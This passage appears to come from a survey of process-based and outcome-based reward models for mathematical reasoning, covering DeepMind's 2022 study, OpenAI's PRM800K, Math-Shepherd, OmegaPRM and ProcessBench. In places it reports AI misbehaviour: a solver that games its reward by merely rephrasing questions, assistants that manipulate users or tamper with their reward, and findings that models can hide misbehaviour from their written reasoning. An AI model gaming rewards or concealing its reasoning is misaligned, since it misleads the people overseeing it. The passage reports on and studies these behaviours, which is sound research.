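PRM-RL treats each step as a separate episode, which brings it close to the rule Christiano proposed in 2014, where the system always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Later events don't change that rating, so any foresight has to come from the annotators, through the part of their instructions about steps that a solver would have to undo.

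Christiano's overseer, however, reflects at length before rating how good an action is, while DeepMind's annotators said only whether the solution was still correct. The annotators also had a reference solution in front of them, which doesn't exist for most of the tasks Christiano had in mind.

### Final answers and reasoning traces

Uesato and colleagues measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of test problems for which the model gives the wrong answer. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one incorrect step. A computer can measure final-answer error, but people have to judge the steps to measure trace error, so two annotators checked solutions to 200 problems for each of ten models.

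The paper gives a safety reason for counting only solutions with correct answers. The researchers were interested in errors that an easy check misses. A program can compare a model's answer with the reference and discard the solution if the answer is wrong, but a solution with a false step and the right answer will pass. Trace error also matters in more ordinary settings. A pupil who asks for help needs a correct explanation, and a person who asks a factual question often can't rely on the answer without seeing its sources.

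The table gives the main results. In majority voting, the system takes the most common final answer among 96 solutions. With a reward model, the system weights each solution's vote by its score, then returns the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

| How the solver learned | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
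| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Five examples, then final-answer RL | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Five examples, then ORM-RL | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| Imitation, then ORM-RL | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then PRM-RL | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

The first two rows compare the two kinds of supervision without any reward model. The final-answer errors are nearly the same, 23.5% and 22.3%, so someone who needs only right answers doesn't have to pay for written solutions. But trace error was 19.8% for the model trained on final answers and 11.4% for the one trained by imitation, and testing only final answers would have missed almost all of this difference.

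The trace errors are rough estimates. The figure of 19.8% is an average over the two annotators. Counting only errors that both annotators found gives 7.9%, and counting errors that either found gives 31.7%. The corresponding figures for imitation are 4.8% and 18.0%, so imitation has the lower trace error either way. The annotators agreed about 87% of solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so two people who usually answer "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.34, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper's appendix prints five randomly chosen trace errors, and the authors disagree with one of them, where an annotator had objected to a blank line.

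The differences at the bottom of the table are too small to mean much. The lowest trace error, 3.4%, came from a model trained to imitate human solutions and then trained against an ORM. The PRM-RL model's error was 3.8%, which is less than one additional flawed solution in 200. When each model wrote a single solution with no selection afterwards, ORM-RL had a somewhat lower final-answer error, 31.2% against 34.4% for PRM-RL. These results don't show that human step labels are worth their cost on GSM8K. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a much larger study, attributed the near-tie in 2022 to the small number of step labels.

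However, using the reward models to select one step at a time raised final-answer error on test problems by about 1 percentage point with the PRM and 3 with the ORM, compared with scoring complete solutions. Often a good next step existed, but all 96 candidates repeated the same mistake. Complete solutions vary more, because small early differences lead them in different directions. Yu and colleagues later argued that an ORM should be better for choosing steps, because it predicts whether the final answer will be correct. They got good results with a search that can keep several unfinished solutions at once, which leaves more room to recover from a bad choice.

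Reward models were also useful for deciding when not to answer. When the imitation model skipped the 30% of problems on which the PRM was least confident, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. For the model trained only on final answers, the reduction was about threefold. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence better when good answers usually come with good steps, but they did not test this explanation.

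### An outcome model that checks steps

The most surprising result was that the ORM, which had learned from final answers alone, agreed with 85% of the human step labels but only 77% of the outcome labels it had trained on.

The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels more often than the final-answer labels, and the result was similar when the researchers looked only at the last step, where nothing remains to be predicted. At that point the two labels differ only if the final answer is right and an earlier step is wrong. Earlier in a solution, part of the gap might be unavoidable, because the ORM has to predict an ending it has not seen, while the step label depends only on the steps already written.

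Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise good steps than to work out the answer itself and compare it with the solution's. The 2021 verifier had already shown signs of this when, in one hand-picked example from Cobbe and colleagues, it gave a low score to a solution with the right answer but a faulty explanation. The DeepMind results also support the idea, since choosing solutions with the ORM instead of a majority vote cut the imitation model's trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error counts only solutions with the right final answer, so a model that judged only answers could not have produced that improvement.

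This also explains why ORM-RL did better than final-answer RL, even though the ORM only estimates whether an answer is right and final-answer RL checks it against the correct answer. Final-answer RL accepts any solution that reaches the right number, even if the reasoning is wrong, as in the solution in which a day contains two days. ORM-RL keeps the solution that the ORM scores highest out of 96 attempts. For models that started from five examples, switching from final-answer RL to ORM-RL reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, with an ORM choosing the solutions in both cases. Uesato and colleagues concluded that low trace error requires either process-based feedback or a reward model that has learned to emulate it.

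They warned that this result might not hold in other domains. An ORM can learn to check steps only if good steps and right answers usually go together, as they do in school arithmetic.

### Outside mathematics

Uesato and colleagues expected the difference between feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers to be relatively small in mathematics, because training on answers also discourages arithmetic errors. In other work, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when a model manipulates users to get better satisfaction ratings.

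Their argument about tampering, with its example of an assistant that nudges its users' preferences, is a stronger version of this concern. They add that a system might eventually take complete control of the process that produces its reward. Designers who penalise tampering whenever they notice it would tend to miss subtler cases, such as decisions that look harmless individually but have a large combined effect. Rating each action separately removes the incentive to tamper, and some of the same researchers had formalised this argument in 2020. The 2022 experiments could not test it because a language model solving a word problem has no users to influence and no access to its own reward.

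The mathematics paper generally recommended outcome-based feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process-based feedback elsewhere. It added that for process-based feedback to be competitive in all domains, people would need to understand the tasks better, perhaps with the help of methods such as amplification and debate. Christiano had earlier faced the same problem of finding a capable enough overseer.

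Later studies suggest that GSM8K understated the difference even within mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (2024), Zheng, Zhang and colleagues asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the first error in solutions by twelve open models. On GSM8K, 3.5% of solutions with correct final answers contained an error, close to DeepMind's best figure. The share was 18.8% on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, which is harder still. The researchers left out about 30% of all solutions because the experts could not agree about them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The share increased with difficulty for every model they tested. By then GSM8K had become too easy to separate the best models, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that about 5% of its problems were faulty.

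Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined how models reach right answers by bad reasoning on harder problems. In one pattern, which they call a miracle step, a solution makes no progress and then suddenly states the correct result. They asked a small model trained on final answers to give its answer without any working. For problems where it had written miracle steps, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. The model had probably memorised some of the answers, since training on outcomes rewards a remembered answer as much as a derived one.

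Stronger models less often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 of them correctly, with flawed reasoning in four, while the smaller o4-mini answered 25 correctly, with flawed reasoning in 12. *FAPO* (2025) offers some support for training on outcomes. It reports that 20% to 40% of correct solutions from various models had flawed reasoning, but that this share fell considerably during training on final answers. Penalising the flawed solutions during training improved performance further.

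## OpenAI's step-level reward model of 2023

Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, all for grade-school arithmetic. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, published in May 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with about 80 times as many labels, a stronger language model and harder problems. Two of the OpenAI researchers, Karl Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, had worked on the 2021 verifier, and a third, Jan Leike, had helped manage the book-summarising project.

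The problems came from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. GSM8K had become too easy by then, since GPT-4 could solve about 92% of it. The best published result on MATH before GPT-4 was 50.3%, according to Lightman's July 2023 talk, *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*.

### Collecting the labels

A single model, the generator, wrote all the solutions that people labelled. It was a version of GPT-4 not yet trained on human feedback, with some extra training on mathematical text. To make it put each step on its own line, the team had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions, kept those with correct final answers and trained the generator on them for one pass. This was meant to teach the format, not new mathematics.

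The labelers were mostly graduate students in mathematics and physics, whom the team had trouble finding. They saw the correct final answer to each problem. Unlike DeepMind's annotators, they didn't see a reference solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

Labelers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, but Lightman and colleagues give two definitions of these labels that don't quite match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a valid but poor suggestion. In the appendix, a step that is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution and neutral if it doesn't. All other steps are negative. A subtly misleading step would be neutral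 under the first definition and probably negative under the second.

One solution in the published data shows how the labels work. The problem asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model's first step restates the problem, and its second proposes factoring both numbers. The labeler marked both steps neutral because they are correct but make no progress yet. The third step says that 200,000 equals 2⁵ × 10⁴, but that product is 320,000, so the labeler marked the step negative. The remaining 13 steps have no labels.

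OpenAI deliberately stopped labelling each solution at its first error to keep the comparison with outcome supervision simple. If a solution is entirely correct, a label for the whole solution and labels for its steps convey the same information. If it contains an error, the step labels add only the location of the first one. Stopping there also meant that the two kinds of supervision took similar labelling effort on tasks without an answer key, where a person can only judge a solution by looking for its first mistake.

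The researchers first built solutions interactively. Labelers rated several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or a neutral one if there were no positives. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of reasonable statements that made hardly any progress. Christiano had argued that individually approved steps add up to behaviour the overseer approves of, but his agent takes the highest-rated action. Labelling a step only as acceptable gives much weaker guidance. The team switched to labelling complete solutions, and the interactive phase supplied only about 5% of the data.

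### Convincing wrong answers

Labeling was expensive, and a reward model learns little from a solution with an obvious mistake. The researchers therefore looked for what they called convincing wrong-answer solutions, which have an incorrect final answer but a high score from the current process reward model (PRM). The PRM must be wrong about at least one step in any such solution, so labeling its steps is likely to correct the PRM. The researchers collected most of the data in ten rounds. In each round, the generator wrote many solutions, the PRM ranked them, labelers labeled the steps of the most convincing wrong-answer solutions, and the researchers retrained the PRM on all the data so far.

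Because this procedure uses final answers to decide which solutions people see, only about 14% of the labeled solutions ended in a correct answer. Labelers therefore seldom saw a correct answer reached by bad reasoning, the kind of solution that trace error measures. A PRM may still learn to catch such solutions, because a false step looks much the same whatever answer follows it, but the data collection did not target them.

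OpenAI released the labels as PRM800K. The raw data contains 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labelers could not complete, about 800,000 labels remain, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To have enough different problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested on the remaining 500.

### Scoring a solution

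The PRM reads a solution and, after each step, gives a probability that the step is correct. Choosing among complete solutions requires one number for each, so Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities together. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the probabilities for the n steps, then

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the PRM's probabilities for each step estimates the probability that every step is correct. Labelling stops at the first error, so the PRM learns to judge each step given that the earlier ones are correct, as the multiplication requires.

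For example, how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or by 3? The answer is 67. The table gives two solutions to this invented problem, with made-up probabilities.

| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 are divisible by 2 | 0.98 | 50 are divisible by 2 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 33 are divisible by 3 | 0.97 | 33 are divisible by 3 | 0.97 |
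| 3 | 16 are divisible by both, so they have been counted twice | 0.94 | 50 + 33 = 83, so the answer is 83 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 50 + 33 − 16 = 67 | 0.96 | | |
| Score | | 0.86 | | 0.19 |

The system returns solution A. Averaging the probabilities would also have favoured A, but by much less (0.96 against 0.72), because B's two good steps would partly make up for its bad one. Multiplication is closer to the rule in Ought's film-review experiment, where one implausible step was enough to reject an argument.

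A drawback is that multiplying the step probabilities penalizes longer solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each score 0.67, while five steps at 0.95 each score 0.77, even though each step of the longer solution is rated more likely to be correct. The researchers also considered scoring a solution by its lowest step probability, which would rank the longer solution higher here.

### What the reward models could pick out

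For each test problem, the generator wrote up to 1,860 solutions and each reward model chose one. The outcome reward model (ORM) was trained on final answers only. The last column of the table shows majority voting, which needs no reward model. To check that the result did not depend on problems GPT-4 might have seen during training, the researchers also used recent American tests: Advanced Placement (AP) exams in three subjects and two mathematics competitions, AMC 10 and AMC 12. On these, each method chose from 100 solutions per problem.

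| Test | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH subset | 500 | 78.2% | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All the exams | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The scores were records in 2023 and are now of historical interest, but the differences between the columns still matter. On MATH, the PRM solved 29 more of the 500 problems than the ORM did, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. It also led in every exam subject. The individual exams are small (one calculus question is worth over two percentage points), but the ORM did worse than a simple vote on all three AP tests. The paper's text gives a total of 224 exam questions, though the rows of its table add up to 234.

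Lightman and colleagues attribute the PRM's lead to credit assignment. On a hard problem, nearly every solution contains a mistake. If the generator succeeds 2% of the time, 98 out of 100 outcome labels are "incorrect", and the ORM must infer where each mistake is. A step label gives the location and confirms that the earlier steps were sound. In his talk, Lightman described trigonometry problems on which 99 solutions contain an algebra mistake and one does not, and the PRM can often find that one.

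### A fairer comparison with smaller models

The large ORM and PRM were trained on different data. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, roughly ten times as many solutions as the PRM, whose training set was mostly convincing solutions with wrong answers. The ORM's labels were also wrong whenever bad reasoning reached the right answer. Either difference could have affected the result, and collecting new human labels to separate their effects would have been too expensive.

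The researchers therefore let the large PRM take the place of the human labelers. They trained small reward models, starting from language models that had used about 200 times less computing power than GPT-4, on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of labels:

1. The large PRM labelled each step.
2. The large PRM labelled each whole solution, and so could reject one with a right answer and a faulty step.
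3. A program checked the final answer.

The small models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data, from one solution per problem to 200. Models trained on the large PRM's verdicts on whole solutions came second, well ahead of those trained on final answers. Part of the ORM's disadvantage therefore came from training labels that rewarded bad reasoning when it reached the right answer. The rest arose because the labels lacked information about where the errors were. Lightman thought that far more data might close the gap between models trained on step labels and those trained on the PRM's whole-solution verdicts.

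It is debatable which of the two outcome-supervised models is the right comparison. Lightman and colleagues prefer the one labelled by the large PRM, because they think right answers reached by faulty reasoning are unusually common in MATH, and they invite readers to decide. But the large PRM learned to check steps from human labels, so a developer who had only final answers could not have produced its labels.

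The researchers used the same arrangement to test the strategy for choosing solutions. They trained a small selector model on one solution per problem, had it score 1,000 more for each, and picked a set in which 80% were the most convincing solutions with wrong answers and the rest were the most convincing of those that remained. Each labelled solution was then worth about 2.6 randomly chosen ones. This figure comes from the slopes of fitted lines, and the labels came from the large PRM, so it only estimates how much human labeling the strategy would save. Lightman described the improvement as "a little bit better, but not a lot better". When the researchers retrained the selector between rounds, as they had done with human labels, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the results were no better.

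### Reconciling the result with 2022

DeepMind had found almost no difference between the PRM and the ORM. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the amount of step supervision. In their small-scale experiments, a little process supervision gave about the same accuracy as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision was more accurate when both had plenty of data. DeepMind had only a small set of step labels, which fits this explanation. The small models also benefited from step labels, so the larger size of the 2023 model was probably not the main reason the results differed.

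The remaining possible explanation is the difficulty of the problems, which the experiments did not vary because all the reward models trained on MATH. On the grade-school arithmetic of GSM8K, DeepMind's ORM had largely learned to check steps from final answers alone, so human step labels had little to add. The credit-assignment argument also implies that step labels should help more on problems where most solutions fail. It is quite possible that the same 800,000 labels would have made less difference on GSM8K.

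Lightman and colleagues also misdescribe how much labeling the earlier study needed. They write that both methods reached similar final-answer error and that process supervision did so "with less data". But according to the abstract by Uesato and colleagues, outcome-based supervision produced similar error rates "with less label supervision". The body of the DeepMind paper agrees with its abstract, since a final answer is far shorter than a written solution.

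The mistake may come from counting labelled solutions. DeepMind's PRM used 1,560, while the ORM trained on 96 for each of about 7,000 problems, or more than 600,000. But a program labelled the ORM's solutions at almost no cost, and the PRM also depended on that data because it began as a copy of the finished ORM. The sentence remains in the version that Lightman and colleagues published at a conference in 2024.

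### A negative alignment tax

Lightman and colleagues discuss accuracy before safety. Their abstract covers logical mistakes, reliable models and the cost of human feedback. In the introduction, the first advantage they give for process supervision is that it locates errors precisely, and they follow this with one sentence on alignment. They return to safety in two paragraphs near the end, where they cite Ought's 2022 essay. They don't cite Christiano's essays on approval-directed agents or his work on amplification.

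The announcement, OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), puts more weight on safety. It opens with the record score, but discusses alignment before the results and states that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. The method could be used that way, but in the experiments the researchers trained reward models to choose among solutions and never used the rewards to improve the generator. In his talk, Lightman returned to the earlier emphasis. He presented his team's central question as how to make language models better at mathematical reasoning, and discussed alignment near the end.

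The paper's main safety claim is that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. Developers are under pressure to release the most capable model, so they are discouraged from using a safer method that performs worse. A negative tax gives them a commercial reason to adopt the safer one. It would also answer the worry of Ought's researchers that outcome-based training would eventually perform better.

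The experiments support a narrow version of the claim. When a fixed model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem, a reward model trained on step labels picks a right answer more often than one trained on final answers. This improves performance, but a method can also make development more expensive or delay release, and Leike's earlier blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, treats these separately from lost performance. Payments for human feedback count as a development cost, and here they were large. A program can label final answers for almost nothing, whereas PRM800K needed around a million judgements from people with advanced training. Lightman expected the cost to rise with the difficulty of the problems, because only people who can solve olympiad problems can supervise solutions to them.

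The claim also assumes that the better-performing method is safer, but the paper doesn't measure safety. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is flawed. It also doesn't report trace error, the share of correct-answer solutions with flawed reasoning, for the solutions that either reward model chose. The small-scale experiment offers indirect evidence. Models trained on the large PRM's whole-solution labels did better than models trained on final answers, presumably because the PRM rejected solutions that reached the right answer by luck. But nobody counted the flawed solutions among the 78.2%, although Uesato and colleagues had reported trace error for their own models six months earlier.

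One would also expect the alignment tax to be lowest in mathematics, where bad steps rarely help and process supervision therefore rules out little that is useful. A negative tax there is weak evidence about tasks in which cheating is rewarded. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew how far their results would extend beyond mathematics, and OpenAI limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". Lightman put it more cautiously in his talk, as a possibility.

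### Whether the steps are the reasoning

Lightman and colleagues call process supervision "inherently safer", arguing that it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought instead of using outcomes as a proxy. But it rewards only the written steps, and DeepMind's researchers had already warned that most of a model's reasoning may happen inside the network, so the written steps may also be only a proxy for that reasoning.

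Later experiments lend this objection some support. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews studies in which models given a hint in the question often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. It also covers work that found a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested how much the answers of 16 recent models depended on individual steps. For most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary to the answer, and the paper calls such reasoning decorative.

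Written reasoning tends to be more faithful on hard problems and in models trained to reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google trained to think at length before answering, needed 54% of its steps on GSM8K. Two of the studies discussed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* found that reasoning also tends to be faithful when a model can't do the task without it. An unnecessary step isn't always misleading, since a model may write out a calculation it could have done without writing it down. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites the 2023 result as a reason to ask whether written steps reflect the real computation, and describes earlier evidence that this depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure.

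A PRM can check a mathematical derivation without knowing anything about the network that wrote it, because a correct derivation is correct however the model arrived at it. But the safety argument relies on the written steps to show whether a system is deceiving someone or pursuing an aim its designers would reject, and a system could leave those things out.

Training on the PRM's scores could make such omissions more likely. Work in 2025 and 2026 found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to keep misbehaving but leave the misbehaviour out of its written steps. Lightman and colleagues could not have observed this in their experiments because they kept the generator fixed throughout.

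## Step-level rewards without human judges

OpenAI's step labels took around a million judgements from people trained in mathematics and physics. Seven months later, in *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) at Peking University, DeepSeek and other institutions described a way to label steps with only a language model and an answer key. They wrote that the cost of human labelling was holding back process reward models (PRMs) in research and in practice. They wanted PRMs because a score for each step shows where an error is, which helps in choosing among solutions and training the model that writes them.

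### Labels from completed solutions

To label a step, the method gives the problem and the solution up to that step to a language model called the completer. The completer finishes the solution several times, and a program compares the final answer of each completion, or rollout, with the known answer.

The soft label for a step is the share of rollouts from it that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one rollout does and 0 otherwise. For example, a solution to the problem about sharing pens might correctly begin with 5 × 12 = 60. If six of eight rollouts from this step reach the right answer, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

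Wang and colleagues define a good step as one that has the potential to lead to the correct answer. They borrowed the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programs use to evaluate a position by exploring the moves that could follow it. They labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, with eight rollouts per step, and trained a PRM on the hard labels.

The PRM then chose among 256 solutions to each test problem. It solved 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points more of the MATH problems than an outcome reward model (ORM) did, depending on which of three large models had written the solutions. On GSM8K its lead was 0.7 to 1.4 points.

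Wang and colleagues also used step rewards to train the solver, which Lightman and colleagues had not done. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, improved from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With rewards from an ORM instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%. After training with step rewards, however, using the PRM to choose among the model's MATH solutions worked slightly worse than a majority vote. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the stronger solver.

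On MATH, their PRM also outperformed one trained on OpenAI's human labels. This doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because the researchers had four times as much data and OpenAI had labeled solutions by GPT-4, whose solutions differed from those of the open models in the test.

To check the labels, they marked 160 steps of GSM8K solutions by hand. With four rollouts per step and their largest completer, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. The method of Li and colleagues, which compares steps with those in successful solutions, was right 75% of the time. Adding more rollouts made the hard labels worse, because a step is labeled correct if even one rollout reaches the right answer. If a wrong step leads to the right answer 5% of the time, the chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 19% with four rollouts and 81% with 32. Soft labels kept improving with more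 rollouts, but PRMs trained on them performed about the same as those trained on hard labels.

### How a bad step earns a good label

The flawed solution to the pens problem, in which two errors cancel, shows what can go wrong. The rollout counts in this table are invented.

| Step | Rollouts that end correctly | Soft label | Hard label | Human label: is everything so far correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
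| 1. 5 boxes of 12 make 50 pens | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 | incorrect |
| 2. 50 − 20 = 30 pens are left | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | incorrect |
| 3. 30 does not divide by 8, so round up to 40 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | incorrect |
| 4. 40 ÷ 8 = 5 pens each | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | incorrect |

The first step is wrong but recoverable. In three rollouts the completer corrects the mistake and starts again from 60, so the hard label is 1. The third step, which introduces ten pens without justification, gets a perfect label of either kind, because any competent completer will go on to divide 40 by 8. The opposite error occurs when a correct first step on a very hard problem gets a 0 because the completer never finishes the solution.

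Yu and colleagues had shown that an ideal ORM learns the probability that an unfinished solution will end correctly. A soft rollout label estimates the same probability. The main difference is that the label uses eight continuations of the same opening, whereas an ORM's training data may contain only one. Rollout labels therefore score every step, but each score depends entirely on final answers. Christiano's argument that an approval-directed agent has no motive to manipulate its overseer relied on ratings that later events could not change, whereas a rollout label is calculated from what happens after the step.

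### Searching for the first error

Rollouts cost less than paying mathematicians, but they still take a lot of compute. A solution with eight steps needs 64 rollouts if each step gets eight. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a procedure from Google that takes less compute. OmegaPRM relies on Lightman and colleagues' observation that a PRM needs labels only up to the first error.

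OmegaPRM finds the first error in a solution by binary search, the way you might find a name in a phone book by repeatedly opening it in the middle. In the paper's example, some rollouts from the fourth step succeed, so the error comes later. Some from the sixth step also succeed, but all those from the seventh fail, so the seventh step contains the first error. Testing these three positions takes 24 rollouts, eight for each. Binary search saves more rollouts on longer solutions, compared with testing every step, because doubling the number of steps adds only one test.

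The search assumes that no rollout recovers from an error. If the completer can repair a mistake in the first half of a solution, the search misses that mistake and moves on to the second half.

OmegaPRM also saves its rollouts and searches them for errors, which produces a tree of solutions that share their opening steps. It prioritizes rollouts that failed from a position where most other attempts succeeded. These resemble the convincing wrong answers that OpenAI had its labelers examine. With the same amount of computation, the researchers obtained 15 million labels from OmegaPRM, 75 times the 200,000 they obtained from testing every step. They kept 1.5 million for training.

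No person reads these steps, so they don't need to make sense on their own. Luo and colleagues treated any run of tokens as a valid step and cut each solution into about 16 pieces of similar length.

The paper's headline result is that Google's Gemini Pro improved from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH test problems. Most of that gain came from sampling many solutions, since a majority vote among 64 solutions already scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes with OmegaPRM's scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them with a PRM trained on OpenAI's human labels added 0.4. For the open model Gemma 2 27B, the majority vote scored 54.7%, weighting with the human-label PRM scored 57.2%, and weighting with OmegaPRM scored 58.2%.

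Luo and colleagues say they developed their method because collecting labels is expensive, and they describe the result as free of human supervision. But they acknowledge in their limitations section that someone still has to supply questions with known answers. The method therefore doesn't yet extend to open-ended tasks, including most of those that led Christiano to propose judging actions.

### Rewarding progress

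By late 2024, PRMs with automatic labels had improved on ORMs by only one or two percentage points when researchers used them to train a solver. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that earlier methods rewarded the wrong quantity. A step's rollout label reflects both the step and the position it started from, so a poor step from a promising position can score higher than an excellent step from a bad position.

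Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55% and another, in a different solution, raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that keeps the highest-scoring solution will keep the first. Setlur and colleagues instead reward the change, which they call progress:

progress = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

The first step now scores −0.05 and the second +0.20. In reinforcement learning, each of these differences is called the advantage of an action. The researchers multiply the advantage by a weight and add it to the usual reward for the outcome.

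The chance that a partial solution reaches a correct answer depends on which model or procedure completes it. If the model being trained completes it, rewarding progress adds nothing, because standard algorithms already compute the same quantity from final answers. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model or procedure, called the prover. A weak prover almost always fails and a strong one almost always succeeds, whichever step it starts from, so the chance of success changes little between steps.

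One way to build a prover is to let the solver make K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. If a good step raises p from 0.1 to 0.2, the prover's probability of success rises from 1 − 0.9ᴷ to 1 − 0.8ᴷ.

| Attempts by the prover (K) | Chance before the step | Chance after the step | Progress |
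|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

In their experiments on MATH, a prover with four attempts also worked best. They used the scores to guide a search that extends several unfinished solutions at once and drops the least promising. The search was over 8% more accurate than choosing among finished solutions with an ORM, and it needed between a fifth and two-thirds of the computation to reach the same accuracy. As rewards in training, progress scores beat outcome rewards by more than 6% and reached the same accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both the 2-billion-parameter and the 9-billion-parameter solver, so a prover can be weaker than the model it helps.

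The experiments also produced a clear case of reward hacking. When the researchers rewarded a solver for a strong prover's chance of success, instead of the change in that chance, the solver learned only to rephrase the question. A rephrased question is no harder for a strong prover, so every such step earned a high reward even though it made no progress toward a solution.

Measuring progress removes this loophole, but the rewards still depend on outcomes. In the table for the pens problem, the step with the invented pens raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 1, so it makes more progress than any other. Setlur and colleagues accept this. They argue that step rewards are there to raise the number of correct answers, and that a model may need repetitive "and even incorrect steps" to discover an answer. They therefore reject the view, which they attribute to Lightman and Uesato's teams,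 that step rewards should mainly measure whether a step is correct or relevant. Stuhlmüller and Byun, by contrast, saw rewarding a component for its own role as a way to avoid optimising the final result.

### Picking answers and finding mistakes

All these methods measured success by final answers. ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team released in December 2024, tests instead whether a model can find mistakes. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level, and for each one the model must identify the first wrong step or mark the whole solution correct.

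The score, known as F1, combines two accuracies, a for the flawed solutions and b for the correct ones:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A model can't get a high F1 score by marking every solution correct. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data, for example, passed 95% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7 out of 100 on those problems.

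Because of such results, members of the same team compared sources of labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They trained PRMs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of labels. The third column of the table gives the average accuracy on seven tests when the PRM picks one of eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Accuracy of chosen answers | ProcessBench F1 |
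|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A larger language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (OpenAI's labels) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The human labels gave by far the best error detection from the least data, although they covered only MATH problems. GSM8K was the only benchmark where the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts beat the one trained on human labels, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2. On the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH, its F1 was 19.8, against 44.3 for the PRM trained on human labels. This pattern fits the weakness in the rollout labels, since right answers with faulty reasoning are rare in grade-school arithmetic and common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues add that rollout labels depend heavily on the model that generates the solutions, so they may transfer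 poorly to solutions by other models.

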